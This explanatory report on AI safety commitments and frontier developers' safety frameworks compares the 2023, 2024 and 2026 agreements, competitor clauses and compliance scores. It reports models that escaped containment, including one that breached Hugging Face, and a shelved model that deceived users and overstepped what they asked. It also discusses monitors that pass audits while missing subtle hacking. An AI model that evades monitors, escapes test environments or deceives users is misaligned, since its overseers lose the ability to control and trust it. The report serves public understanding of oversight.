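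Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who leads the *International AI Safety Report*, particularly welcomed the promise to halt models that present extreme risks. But he said the voluntary commitment would "obviously have to be accompanied by other regulatory measures" (Computer Weekly, *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*).

### Commitments in China and India

Three Chinese companies have signed the Seoul text, but Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot, which make some of China's strongest models, have not. Alibaba and DeepSeek did sign domestic safety commitments, which China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance published in December 2024 with 17 signatories, including Baidu, Huawei and Tencent. The signatories promised to set up safety teams, red-team their models, protect data and infrastructure, be more open about their models, and support research on frontier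 safety. Much of this overlaps with the White House list of 2023, so Chinese and American developers have made similar promises on several points in separate agreements.

At the New Delhi summit in February 2026, international and Indian developers accepted another joint text, the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. It focuses more on who benefits from AI than on catastrophic risk. The companies agreed to share anonymous, aggregated findings about how people use AI, partly to help governments study its effects on jobs and skills. They also agreed to improve how they test models in different languages and cultural settings. Neither promise defines when a model is too dangerous to release, though the language testing could help safety, since a model that refuses a dangerous request in English might answer it in a language that its developer tested less.

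### The 2026 Accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is much shorter than the Seoul text, at two pages, one of which holds the signatures. Its inner title is "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". President Trump signed it, along with Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Sundar Pichai for Google, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Jensen Huang for Nvidia, Greg Brockman for OpenAI and Elon Musk for xAI. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) explain in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* that "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general. The Accord therefore applies to the frontier models that companies are building now, as well as to any future AI that surpasses people.

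Most of the wording appears in webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026). The signatories start from the principle that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely", and each agrees to set up four layers of controls and audits:

1. **Internal controls.** The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment (whether they behave as intended) during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. It also ensures that its models do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways.
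2. **An internal checking team.** This team makes sure that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. **An external auditor or evaluator.** An independent outsider assesses whether the controls work.
4. **A committee of the board.** Independent directors receive reports from the people running the controls and from both sets of auditors, and make sure that the company fixes what they find.

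Both the internal team and the outside auditor have to check whether the controls are "operating as intended", but the company decides what the controls are intended to do. If a company designs a monitor to catch only crude attempts by its models to break into other systems, and the monitor catches them, an auditor could truthfully report that it is operating as intended, even though it would miss subtler ones. A shared standard for how good a monitor must be would solve this problem, and the signatories' regular meetings on standards are the only part of the Accord that could produce one.

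The Accord lacks penalties and risk thresholds, and at its signing it also had no deadlines and no limit on how quickly a company could train or release models. On 3 December 2026, the companies met the administration's Super Intelligence Force, a task force chaired by Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) gives the resulting deadlines. By 31 December, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and "aim to" hold a meeting of the independent board committee.

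A company could therefore hire its auditor a month before it has standards for the auditor to check. That is manageable, since an audit takes time to plan, but the auditor also has no deadline for finishing. The dates are as voluntary as the rest of the Accord, but they let outsiders see whether a company has taken the first steps, which was difficult with the September text alone.

### The case for the Accord and the critics' reply

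Zuckerberg made the supporters' case most clearly when he called the Accord "a start and an accord that the whole industry could come to" (The Hitavada, *Tech giants vow to safeguard ‘super intelligence’*, 2026). The signatories disagree about how dangerous their technology is, so a text with firm thresholds might have attracted fewer of them than this undemanding one did. Once every company has an auditor and a board committee, a later agreement could also give the auditors and committees stricter standards to apply.

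Not all of the Accord's supporters expect a stricter agreement to follow. Amodei told reporters that the Accord was only "a start", a view Zuckerberg shares, but Basu reports that David Sacks, an AI adviser to Trump, treated the work as finished. The December deadlines are some evidence for Amodei and Zuckerberg's view, since they added detail to the Accord within about two months, but they added no new duties.

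Critics object that a moral obligation is a poor way to regulate companies. The main problem is that outsiders have no remedy if a company ignores it. A *Newsweek* commentary, summarised in *Media Monitor* (2026), called morality perhaps the last word one might associate with America's corporate boardrooms. This is unfair to some executives, who may well feel bound by what they signed.

The Accord may also add little to what companies were already doing. *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that the six companies had already adopted several of its practices, and that the leading developers already had controls on dangerous behaviour. Deutscher adds that such controls sometimes fail. For example, the OpenAI model behind the breach of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, got past a mechanism meant to keep it off the internet.

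This objection is strongest for the internal controls. It is weaker for the outside auditors, because a deadline for hiring auditors would serve little purpose if all six companies already had suitable ones. The Accord probably adds most by having independent people examine controls that companies previously checked themselves.

### How the wording changed from 2023 to 2026

The table compares the White House, Seoul and 2026 texts, which deal most directly with severe risks from frontier models.

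| | White House, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 | The 2026 Accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main duties | Test, secure and report on new models | Publish a framework for severe risks and follow it | Set up four layers of controls and audits |
| Thresholds | None | Each company sets its own | None |
| Duty to stop | None | Yes, if safeguards cannot keep risks below the thresholds | None |
| Deadline | Immediate effect | Framework due by the summit in France | None at signing; first dates now fall in December 2026 and January 2027 |
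| Outside check | Independent experts help with red-teaming | Outside evaluations "as appropriate" | An independent auditor or evaluator for each company |
| Public reporting | A report for each significant new release within scope | A framework and information on how the company applies it, with exceptions | None in the four layers |
| Penalty | None | None | None |
| Signatories | 7 in July and 8 in September | 16, later 20 | 6 |

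The Accord's wording on supervision is stricter than Seoul's. The Seoul text let companies decide when an outside evaluation was appropriate, but the Accord requires an external auditor or evaluator at every company. The Accord also gives independent directors specific duties, while the Seoul text mentions only internal governance and the assignment of roles. The Accord's monitoring applies throughout training, without the Seoul text's qualifier "as appropriate".

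The promise about hacking by models is stricter too. In 2023, companies agreed to give attention to cyber capabilities in their tests. In 2026, they agreed to ensure that their models do not hack or access systems in unintended ways, which is a promise about results. Mascellino links the 2026 wording to incidents that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had disclosed, in which models reached beyond their test environments.

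On the other hand, the Accord has no equivalent of Seoul's thresholds or its duty to stop. Its auditors report to the board, and the four layers include no promise to publish what the auditors find. The layers also leave out the earlier promises to protect model weights, reward outsiders who report flaws and label AI-generated material. The language about future law is softer too. In 2023, the White House said that managing AI's risks "will require new laws, rules, oversight, and enforcement", whereas the Accord's signatories said only that it "may make sense" to turn their commitments into law over time.

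If a developer's unreleased model broke out of its test environment, the company's obligations would differ under each text. The July 2023 red-teaming duty concerned public releases, so the company would have promised little beyond keeping the model's weights secure. Under the Seoul text, it would have to assess whether the model's risks exceeded the company's own thresholds and stop development if it could not bring the risks back below them. Under the Accord, the escape itself would show that the company had broken its promise. The board committee would have to make sure the company fixed the problem, but training could continue in the meantime.

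No wording of the Accord made public so far replaces the Seoul commitments. All six signatories had already accepted those commitments, Nvidia in 2025 and the other five in 2024, so on paper each still has Seoul's duty to stop.

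## What does each company promise alone, and what lets it back out?

In Seoul, companies accepted a duty to stop at certain thresholds, and each company sets those thresholds in its own policy. The policies follow much the same steps but differ in who decides, which activities must stop and how far a rival's behaviour can excuse a weaker safeguard.

### From a dangerous capability to a release decision

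OpenAI took its Astra model through the whole sequence in August and September 2026. The rules come from OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025).

1. **Name the dangerous capabilities.** OpenAI tracks three: help with biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself.
2. **Set thresholds.** At the High level, a model significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm. At the Critical level, it creates a new kind of risk. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and write working attacks on them without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack from a general goal.
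3. **Test the model.** After several days of tests and advice from experts, OpenAI concluded on 6 August that it could not rule out the Critical level.
4. **Apply safeguards.** A High model needs them before release, and a Critical model needs them during development too. OpenAI therefore restricted Astra's access to networks and tools, monitored its work as an agent, and paused internal activities that did not yet meet the stricter rules.
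5. **Decide.** An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation, and OpenAI's leadership decides whether to release the model.

OpenAI described the August steps in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). On 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, it confirmed the Critical rating, its first for any model. It released GPT-6 Astra the same month.

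OpenAI applied its threshold cautiously, tightening its safeguards when it could no longer rule out the danger instead of waiting for proof. But the framework requires only that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and OpenAI judges what is sufficient. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a blog post about the 2025 text, calls the new structure more sensible than the old one, but objects that the sections on safeguards don't specify how sure OpenAI has to be that the safeguards work.

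The procedure also depends on having people to run it. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, in July 2026. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains.

Google DeepMind follows version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework*, published in April 2026. Its main thresholds, called Critical Capability Levels, cover weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and AI research. Google also sets lower "alert thresholds" to give warning that a model might reach a critical level before the next full assessment. If a model reaches a critical level, staff must write a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. For misuse risks, Google requires deployment safeguards only before external release, so it can keep training the model and using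 it internally without them. By contrast, OpenAI requires safeguards during development once a model reaches OpenAI's own Critical level.

Anthropic no longer ties each threshold to a fixed list of safeguards. Every three to six months, it publishes a risk report on all its public models and on any internal ones that pose significantly greater risks than those in earlier reports. In the report, it has to explain why the benefits justify the remaining risks. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether development or release can continue. If Anthropic releases a significantly more capable model between reports, it has to publish a separate analysis of that model's risks.

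METR's December 2025 comparison of Meta's and xAI's policies shows how much the strength of a promise can vary. Meta promised to stop developing a model that reached its critical threshold if it could not reduce the risk. xAI relied more on numerical test scores, which should make a breach easier to identify, but it said it "may utilize" its thresholds and procedures. METR found conditions for halting release in xAI's policy, but none for halting development.

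### What a rival's behaviour can change

A competitor clause lets a company relax a safeguard if a rival goes ahead without it. The usual justification is marginal risk, the danger that one more model adds to the existing danger. If anyone can already get help with a cyberattack from a rival's unprotected model, a second unprotected model may add little risk.

OpenAI introduced a clause in April 2025 that lets it "adjust" its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risk has changed and judge that relaxing its safeguards would not "meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm". It must also acknowledge the change publicly and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. The Decoder reported the clause and its main condition. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause and noted that OpenAI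 had earlier promised to release nothing above "medium risk".

These conditions make the clause stricter than a simple right to match competitors, but the least careful developer still influences how far OpenAI can lower its safeguards. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards score 8 out of 10 and a careless rival's score 2. OpenAI could lower its own to 3, which is still more protective than the rival's, as long as it judged that the overall risk had barely changed.

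The clause was apparently still in force in September 2026, since OpenAI linked to the April 2025 announcement when it applied the framework to Astra. The company published a separate document about its legal duties in May 2026, but OpenAI (2026) described the older framework as the foundation of its approach. In August, the company said it would revise that framework too.

In its best-known sentence about rivals, Google says that adopting certain safeguards would protect society "only if all relevant organizations provide similar levels of protection". That sentence is more an explanation than an escape clause. Later, the document permits Google to consider other public models' capabilities and safeguards when deciding whether the risk of misuse is acceptable. If those models are similarly capable and have few safeguards, Google reasons that the marginal risk of releasing its own is "likely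 low".

This is easier to use than OpenAI's clause because it is part of Google's ordinary judgement about a release and doesn't need a special announcement to trigger it. But Google considers rivals' models when it assesses misuse by outsiders, and not when it assesses the deployment risks of models that can automate AI research. That distinction makes sense because a criminal who already has one dangerous AI assistant may gain little from another, while a model that sabotages its own developer's work is an additional danger whatever other companies have released.

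Google's security rules refer to rivals in both cases. Google can give a model less protection against theft than recommended if it judges the model's security adequate, for example because it matches that of comparable models. Google has since made the recommendation itself stricter, according to *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI* (Rijo, 2026).

Anthropic's 2025 policy included a footnote under which the company might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate. The 2026 rewrite replaced this footnote with a fuller treatment of competitors, which is still in version 3.4, the version listed as current on Anthropic's policy page on 2 December 2026.

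The present policy has three promises about competitors:

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has, or will soon have, a "highly capable" model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | Delay development and release as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
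| Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong argument for safety | Match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, delaying if necessary |
| One competitor has a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

The second promise is a conditional commitment, a promise to act only if others verifiably do the same. This suits a stag hunt, but Anthropic needs strong evidence about every relevant competitor, so one secretive company could keep the promise from applying.

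None of the three promises covers a close race against a careless rival, the case that worries Anthropic most. Anthropic may continue in such a race, but it has extra duties if its decision depends largely on marginal risk. It must compare its models and safeguards with competitors', explain the benefits of continuing and report what it has done to encourage regulation. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the risk report. These duties make it harder to use a rival as an excuse, but both bodies are part of Anthropic's own governance structure.

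Meta's less obvious clause bases its thresholds on whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario. If "uniquely" means that no other available tool could enable the scenario, a rival's release could move Meta's model below a threshold without any change to the model or to Meta's policy.

### Anthropic's rewrite of February 2026

Before the rewrite, Anthropic had promised not to release a model unless its capabilities were sufficiently far below the next threshold or the company had put the safeguards for that threshold in place.

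Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy took effect on 24 February 2026 and turned the stricter standards into recommendations for the whole industry. For example, Anthropic recommends that a developer whose models can automate AI research should be able to protect them even from attacks backed by leading states. For its own such models, Anthropic plans to pursue ambitious security research, monitor all of its critical AI development and have its risk reports reviewed externally, but it does not guarantee that level of protection.

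The company's main reasons for the change were that pausing alone would be dangerous, that no company could meet the security standards by itself, and that tests were inconclusive. It also found fixed lists of safeguards for future models too rigid. Under the new policy, a developer would instead have to argue that its models were safe, using whatever evidence and safeguards suited those models.

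On a critical reading, Anthropic withdrew a burdensome promise just as it was about to matter. The timing gives this some support. On 10 February, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic reported that it was becoming "increasingly difficult" to rule out that its models had reached the threshold for automating AI research. It had concluded that its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, was below the threshold, but a later model might well reach it.

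There is also evidence that Anthropic didn't simply want less scrutiny. Crossing the threshold would have obliged it to argue that it had dealt with the risks of a model pursuing its own goals. Anthropic judged that Opus 4.6 fell short of the threshold, but it published a report on the model's sabotage risk rather than wait, because it didn't want to rely only on that subjective judgement.

Inconclusive tests gave Anthropic a good reason to replace fixed scores with broader arguments in the rewrite. They don't justify dropping the promise to stop, since uncertainty about whether a model is dangerous usually strengthens the case for waiting. Only the argument about rivals supports dropping it, and that argument concerned a situation that Anthropic expected but did not yet face.

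The new policy removed limits but also added goals. Anthropic publishes them in a safety roadmap and grades its own progress. The goals are "not hard commitments", although the company says it will try not to weaken them merely because it can't meet them. By April, it had met two: launching a set of ambitious research projects and completing an internal report on how keeping user data for different periods could improve its safeguards. Neither shows much about whether the company would make a major sacrifice. It then replaced the first goal with more detailed goals for carrying out the projects.

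In the same month, Anthropic clarified that it remained free to pause even when the policy didn't require it, and it now states in the policy that it would "strongly consider" doing so. This wording expresses a willingness to pause but, unlike the 2023 promise, doesn't let outsiders say in advance when Anthropic should.

### What explains the other revisions

The table shows the most informative changes to the three leading companies' policies and practices. The explanations in the last column are judgements based on the companies' reasons and the circumstances.

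| Date | Change | Direction | Likeliest explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Anthropic extends the interval between full tests from three months to six | Looser | Experience with a rushed schedule, and ambiguous wording |
| October 2024 | Anthropic makes a model's ability to survive and copy itself a reason for more tests, no longer an automatic trigger for stronger safeguards | Looser | A new view of the danger |
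| April 2025 | OpenAI adds its competitor clause | Looser | Rivals |
| May 2025 | Anthropic excludes all sophisticated insiders from the thieves its security standard must stop | Looser | A new view of the danger, though the standard also became easier to meet |
| February 2026 | Anthropic drops its unilateral promise to pause and adds regular risk reports | Mixed | Rivals and inconclusive tests |
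| April 2026 | Google adds lower "tracked" thresholds for weapons, AI research and misalignment | Stricter | A new view of the danger |
| April and July 2026 | Anthropic redefines its threshold for automated AI research | Narrower | Ambiguous wording |
| August 2026 | OpenAI expands monitoring and tightens isolation during training | Stricter | New evidence from an incident |

Only two of these changes are obviously related to competitors, but both narrow the circumstances in which a company has to hold back, so they matter more than their number suggests. Competition may also have influenced other changes without being a stated reason. For example, a company in a hurry has a motive to conclude that a burdensome safeguard is unnecessary.

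The 2024 revision shows how hard it can be to tell whether a company changed a rule because it was unclear or because it was inconvenient. Anthropic's rule required tests every three months, and it had finished one set three days late. It argued that the interval was poorly defined and that frequent deadlines led to worse tests, then extended the interval to six months. It also admitted that some tests had left out basic techniques for bringing out a model's full abilities. Anthropic deserves credit for disclosing these shortfalls, which it judged to pose no more than minimal risk. But the same company missed the deadline, explained why the miss was harmless, and wrote the easier rule.

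The threshold for automated AI research is hard to word. Anthropic considers a model to have crossed it if the model could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost. A dramatic acceleration of AI progress also counts, meaning progress at twice the earlier rate for reasons that plausibly include AI doing the research.

Suppose that computing power normally triples each year, and so does the efficiency with which developers use it. Effective computing power then becomes 3 × 3 = 9 times as large in a year. Doubling the rate of progress would fit two years of that growth into one, making it 9 × 9 = 81 times as large. In April 2026, Anthropic clarified that it meant doubling the pace of progress itself, not the productivity of its researchers, because doubling the work that goes into research needn't double what comes out.

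In the July revision, Anthropic dealt with a harder case, in which AI keeps progress from slowing. If progress would have slowed to threefold a year without AI's help, but AI keeps it at ninefold, then AI has doubled the rate, because a ninefold gain equals two successive threefold gains. Yet the pace looks normal. Anthropic decided that this would not cross the threshold, because the policy is meant to catch the start of runaway self-improvement. That is defensible, but the definition also determines which models are "highly capable". The first two promises about competitors and the requirement for a full external review apply only to such models, so a narrower definition delays all three.

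### Restraint without an agreement

The clauses show when a company may relax its safeguards, but companies have also held back even though competitors had not agreed to do the same. OpenAI's decisions in 2026 are the best-documented examples.

After its agents broke into the Hugging Face platform in July, OpenAI stopped some uses of its frontier models in its research clusters. It then paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which models learn from rewards, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. In mid-August its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) puts the extra monitoring at roughly 20 percent of the computing power used by the activity being monitored. OpenAI also reported "great cost and delays" from securing its research systems, but gave no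 total.

This restraint shows that a developer can accept a substantial delay without waiting for its rivals. It doesn't show that OpenAI would slow down for the public's benefit alone, because the incident had embarrassed the company and exposed it to legal risk, and its own research systems needed protection. The response also went beyond a temporary delay. By November, OpenAI was monitoring all internal uses of its models that involved tools, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026).

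On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model showed high levels of deception and went beyond what users had asked it to do without checking with them (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

OpenAI gave up a product that could have been much better at working without human help. But it had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier in September and two other models the week before, as Gangwar (2026) noted in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*. It still had new models to sell, and it released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. A deceptive agent would also have been a poor product for businesses. The financial cost isn't public, but these circumstances suggest it was far smaller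 than the cost of leaving the frontier race.

Two days after OpenAI's announcement, Google restricted its most powerful model, Gemini 4 Argon, to a limited group for the time being, according to Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). On 13 October, Google published an account of its safety work on the model, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026). It is more likely that both companies were responding to similar problems than that Google was following OpenAI's example, because two days is very little time to plan a restricted release. The White House had also hosted the signing of the 2026 Accord between the two events.

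Anthropic had already restricted a release in April 2026. Citing a leap in hacking ability, it gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, to help them secure their software. In June it launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. Anthropic gave up about two months of wider sales of a model at that level, although it could still learn from the selected users and benefit from the attention. Google made a similar decision nearly six months after Anthropic's, but a company could easily think of using trusted early users by itself.

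In each of these cases, the developer delayed or limited one model but remained in the market. None of the cases tested whether a company would stay behind its rivals for long if it could not make its models safe enough.

### Did one policy lead the others to write theirs?

Anthropic published its first policy in September 2023, hoping to start a "race to the top", in which companies compete to be safer or copy one another's good practices. OpenAI published a framework that December, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024, just before the Seoul summit. The Seoul deadline did not yet apply to any of the three, so the order fits the claim that Anthropic's example influenced the other two.

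It also fits at least one other explanation. METR introduced the general idea of such policies in 2023, before Anthropic adopted it. The companies could have learned from METR, from one another or from both. A written policy was also a fairly easy way to respond to the public pressure on all three.

The later policies are weaker evidence still. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists nine more, from Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and Nvidia. By then the Seoul signatories had promised to publish such policies, and several of these companies did so in February 2025, just before the deadline. The joint promise explains this timing better than imitation of Anthropic does, although Anthropic's example may have helped persuade governments to ask for the policies. Magic is the most useful exception because it published its policy in 2024 but didn't join the Seoul commitments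 until the following February, so it wasn't simply meeting a duty it had already accepted.

Similar content is better evidence of borrowing than dates alone. In October 2024, Anthropic introduced separate reports on what its models could do and how well its safeguards worked. Six months later, OpenAI added its own Safeguards Reports to its existing reports on capabilities. This looks like borrowing, though any company using thresholds would eventually need to document both. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continued. Google already used safety cases and Anthropic had drawn on them in 2024, but all three companies could have taken the idea from older safety-critical industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

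Companies can copy each other's exceptions as well as their safeguards. Anthropic published its footnote about less careful rivals in October 2024, and OpenAI published its competitor clause in April 2025. If the order of publication is evidence that companies copied Anthropic's thresholds and reports, it is equally good evidence that OpenAI copied its exception. A leading company's example probably helped make written safety policies normal, but there is much less evidence that it made rivals' promises stricter.

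## Have companies kept their joint promises?

People use "compliance" for three things. A company may publish the document it promised, do what the document says, or do enough to reduce the danger the promise was meant to address. In 2023, for example, companies promised to red-team their new models. A company could publish an impressive account of its red team yet barely test its latest model. It could also run every test it had described and still miss a dangerous ability. Or it could test thoroughly and publish nothing, so outsiders couldn't tell whether it had tested.

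Publication is the easiest of the three for outsiders to check, so most of the evidence on compliance concerns documents.

### Scores for the White House commitments

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored the fifteen companies that signed in 2023, plus Apple, which joined in July 2024. The paper divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the commitments' own wording. The three indicators for red-teaming were whether a company tests its models internally, whether it brings in outside testers, and whether the tests cover all the risks the commitment lists. Scoring all sixteen companies on every indicator produced 480 scores.

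A company earned a point if documents it had published by 31 December 2024 gave enough evidence that it had done what the indicator describes. The researchers read blog posts, technical reports and policies, and used an AI search tool to find more. They excluded leaks, news reports and outside analysis, so each company's score depended on what it chose to publish.

Two researchers independently scored all 480 items and agreed on 363, or 76 percent. The whole team settled the rest. Two people guessing at random would agree about half the time, so 76 percent is fairly modest. The researchers attribute much of the disagreement to the vague wording of the commitments.

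The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI came first with 83 percent, followed by Anthropic with 80, Google with 77 and Microsoft with 73. Apple came last with 13 percent, but it had signed only five months before the cut-off.

| Commitment | Average score | Main reason for the score |
|---|---|---|
| Watermarks and other labels | 92% | Companies that make no images or audio got credit anyway; the eight that do averaged 84% |
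| Public reports on models | 64% | All 16 companies reported capabilities, but only five reported safety evaluations |
| Research on harms to society | 55% | Only Google and Inflection showed that they empower their trust and safety teams |
| Sharing information about risks | 53% | All 16 had joined a suitable forum, but only Anthropic and OpenAI showed that they shared non-public information with the government |
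| Red-teaming | 35% | Only Anthropic and OpenAI covered every listed risk |
| AI for society's problems | 35% | No company earned the point for helping citizens understand AI |
| Rewards for reporting flaws | 34% | Eight companies scored zero |
| Security of model weights | 17% or 23% | Most companies scored zero |

The paper gives two average scores for the commitment to secure model weights, 17 percent in the abstract and 23 percent in the results. The whole difference comes from Palantir, which scores zero in the paper's text and 100 percent in its table. With either average, this commitment has the lowest score, which is worrying because someone who steals a model's weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards.

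Companies did well when they had promised something they wanted to do anyway. All sixteen described what their models could do, which also serves as advertising. Far fewer published safety evaluation results, which might put customers off. The average score therefore probably overstates how much the commitments changed companies' behavior. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report what they did differently because of a promise, which none of the 30 indicators measures.

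An earlier survey supports this conclusion. A year after the first signing, the journalist Melissa Heikkilä asked the seven original signatories what they had done, and all but Inflection replied. According to Wang and colleagues' summary, she found progress on red-teaming, watermarking and safety research, but less on sharing information and letting outsiders report flaws.

### Why a zero doesn't prove a breach

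Only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, obliges companies to publish anything. A company could protect its model weights very well, say nothing about it, and score zero. It might have a good reason to say nothing, since describing its defences in detail could help a thief. A company that shares information with a government may also not be free to reveal it.

The July 2023 promises cover only models more powerful than the industry's frontier, but Wang and colleagues scored each company on its flagship model, which the promises might not have covered.

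The scores can also be too high, because the researchers gave credit for a constructive step even when the company was also doing something that worked against it. Meta's work with two child-protection organisations earned it the point for protecting children, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

Still, the need for secrecy doesn't fully excuse the low security scores. At least one company met each of the three security indicators using public documents, so companies can describe some protections without revealing much. A score of zero is best read as meaning that the public can't confirm whether the company kept its promise.

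Some companies have published their own assessments, and Wang and colleagues disagreed with several. Meta argued that publishing material about its models met the commitment to share information, but the researchers gave credit only for sharing beyond public disclosure. Salesforce pointed to its rewards for people who find security flaws, but didn't specify that the programme covered its AI systems. The researchers preferred Anthropic's web page, which lists each promise beside what the company has done about it, though they didn't treat the page as proof.

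### Why the early signatories scored higher

The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69 percent, compared with 45 percent for the eight that signed that September. The July group had two extra months, but both groups had more than fifteen months before the cut-off. Wang and colleagues suggest that the commitments were a better fit for what the July companies already did in their ordinary business. Some commitments also made little sense for some of the September companies, such as protecting model weights at a company that mostly doesn't develop models.

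Scores differ more sharply by membership of the Frontier Model Forum. Its six members had the six highest scores and averaged 74 percent, while the other companies averaged 41 percent. Inflection, which signed in July but never joined the Forum, scored 37 percent, below the average for companies that signed in September. This is weak evidence, because Inflection is only one company and Microsoft had hired most of its staff in March 2024, but the kind of company that signed seems to matter more than the date of signing.

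Forum membership may explain little of the gap in scores. It helped companies earn a point for sharing information about risks, but one indicator is worth only 3.3 percentage points, a tenth of the gap. The Forum's members are also among the richest and most closely watched AI developers, and they might have scored just as well without it.

### Who published a framework after Seoul?

The Seoul commitments are easier to check because publication was itself part of the promise. The original sixteen signatories had until the summit in France in February 2025 to publish a safety framework. METR keeps a list of all twenty signatories, which showed the following in December 2025:

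| | Original sixteen | Four later signatories |
|---|---|---|
| Published a safety framework | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI, xAI | Magic, Nvidia |
| Published something else | IBM, Samsung | None |
| Had not published a framework | Inflection, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu.ai | 01.AI, MiniMax |

Most of the ten original signatories in the first row published a framework by the deadline. xAI had only a draft by then and finished its framework in August 2025, six months late. IBM summarised its existing AI governance but did not publish a framework for severe risks. Samsung's framework covers AI that runs on devices such as phones.

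Four of the original sixteen had therefore published no framework ten months after the deadline. Failing to publish one breaks the commitment, unless a company can argue that it no longer builds frontier models. Inflection might reasonably argue this, but it would be harder for Mistral AI and Zhipu.ai, which have both kept releasing new general-purpose models.

A framework can also leave out the thresholds or the duty to stop that the Seoul text requires. METR compared the twelve policies and found that nine included capability thresholds and nine included conditions for halting deployment. Only six included both of these and conditions for halting development: those of Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

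Twelve of the twenty signatories had published a policy, but only six of those policies had all the main parts. METR's categories don't match the Seoul text exactly, and a company could define an intolerable risk without using a capability threshold. But the count predates February 2026, when Anthropic made its promises to delay depend largely on its competitors, so a strict reader might now count five.

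It is much harder to establish whether companies follow their frameworks. Most of the evidence comes from the companies themselves, as with OpenAI's account of how it handled Astra. These accounts may well be accurate, but a company is more likely to publicise a rule it followed than one it ignored.

Employees could correct that bias if they felt safe speaking up. In *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, Koch (2026) argues that OpenAI's latest firings show the danger of relying on companies to supervise themselves. Koch helps whistleblowers at AI companies and so has a stake in the argument, but insiders are often the only people who would know if a company had skipped a test.

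### Models released before their safety reports

Three releases in 2025 led to some of the best-known accusations of broken promises. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March and published its model card, a short account of the model's abilities and safety tests, about three weeks later. Google said the first release was experimental. In August, 60 British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was meeting them and that the model had undergone rigorous safety checks, including some by outside testers.

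OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April without a safety report, saying the model wasn't at the frontier and so didn't need one. xAI released Grok 4 in July, calling it the most intelligent model in the world, but didn't publish a model card until August. Dan Hendrycks, an adviser to xAI, said the company had tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities before the release, but the public couldn't see the results.

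OpenAI has the best defence under the wording of the promises, because the reporting duty in the July 2023 White House commitments applies only to models above the industry's frontier. xAI could hardly use that defence for a model it had advertised as the world's best. But xAI never signed those commitments, and the Seoul text requires companies to assess a model before deployment but sets no date for publishing the results.

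Google signed both. Its White House promise was to report on significant new releases, but not necessarily on the day of release, so a three-week delay isn't clearly a breach. But the delay defeats much of the purpose of a report, because people were already using Gemini 2.5 Pro before independent researchers could read how Google had tested it. Google called the release experimental, but it was still public.

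All three disputes were about publication. If Google and xAI tested their models properly before release, the public was badly informed but no less safe. If they didn't, publishing a model card weeks later couldn't undo the risk of releasing them.

### Grading safety as a whole

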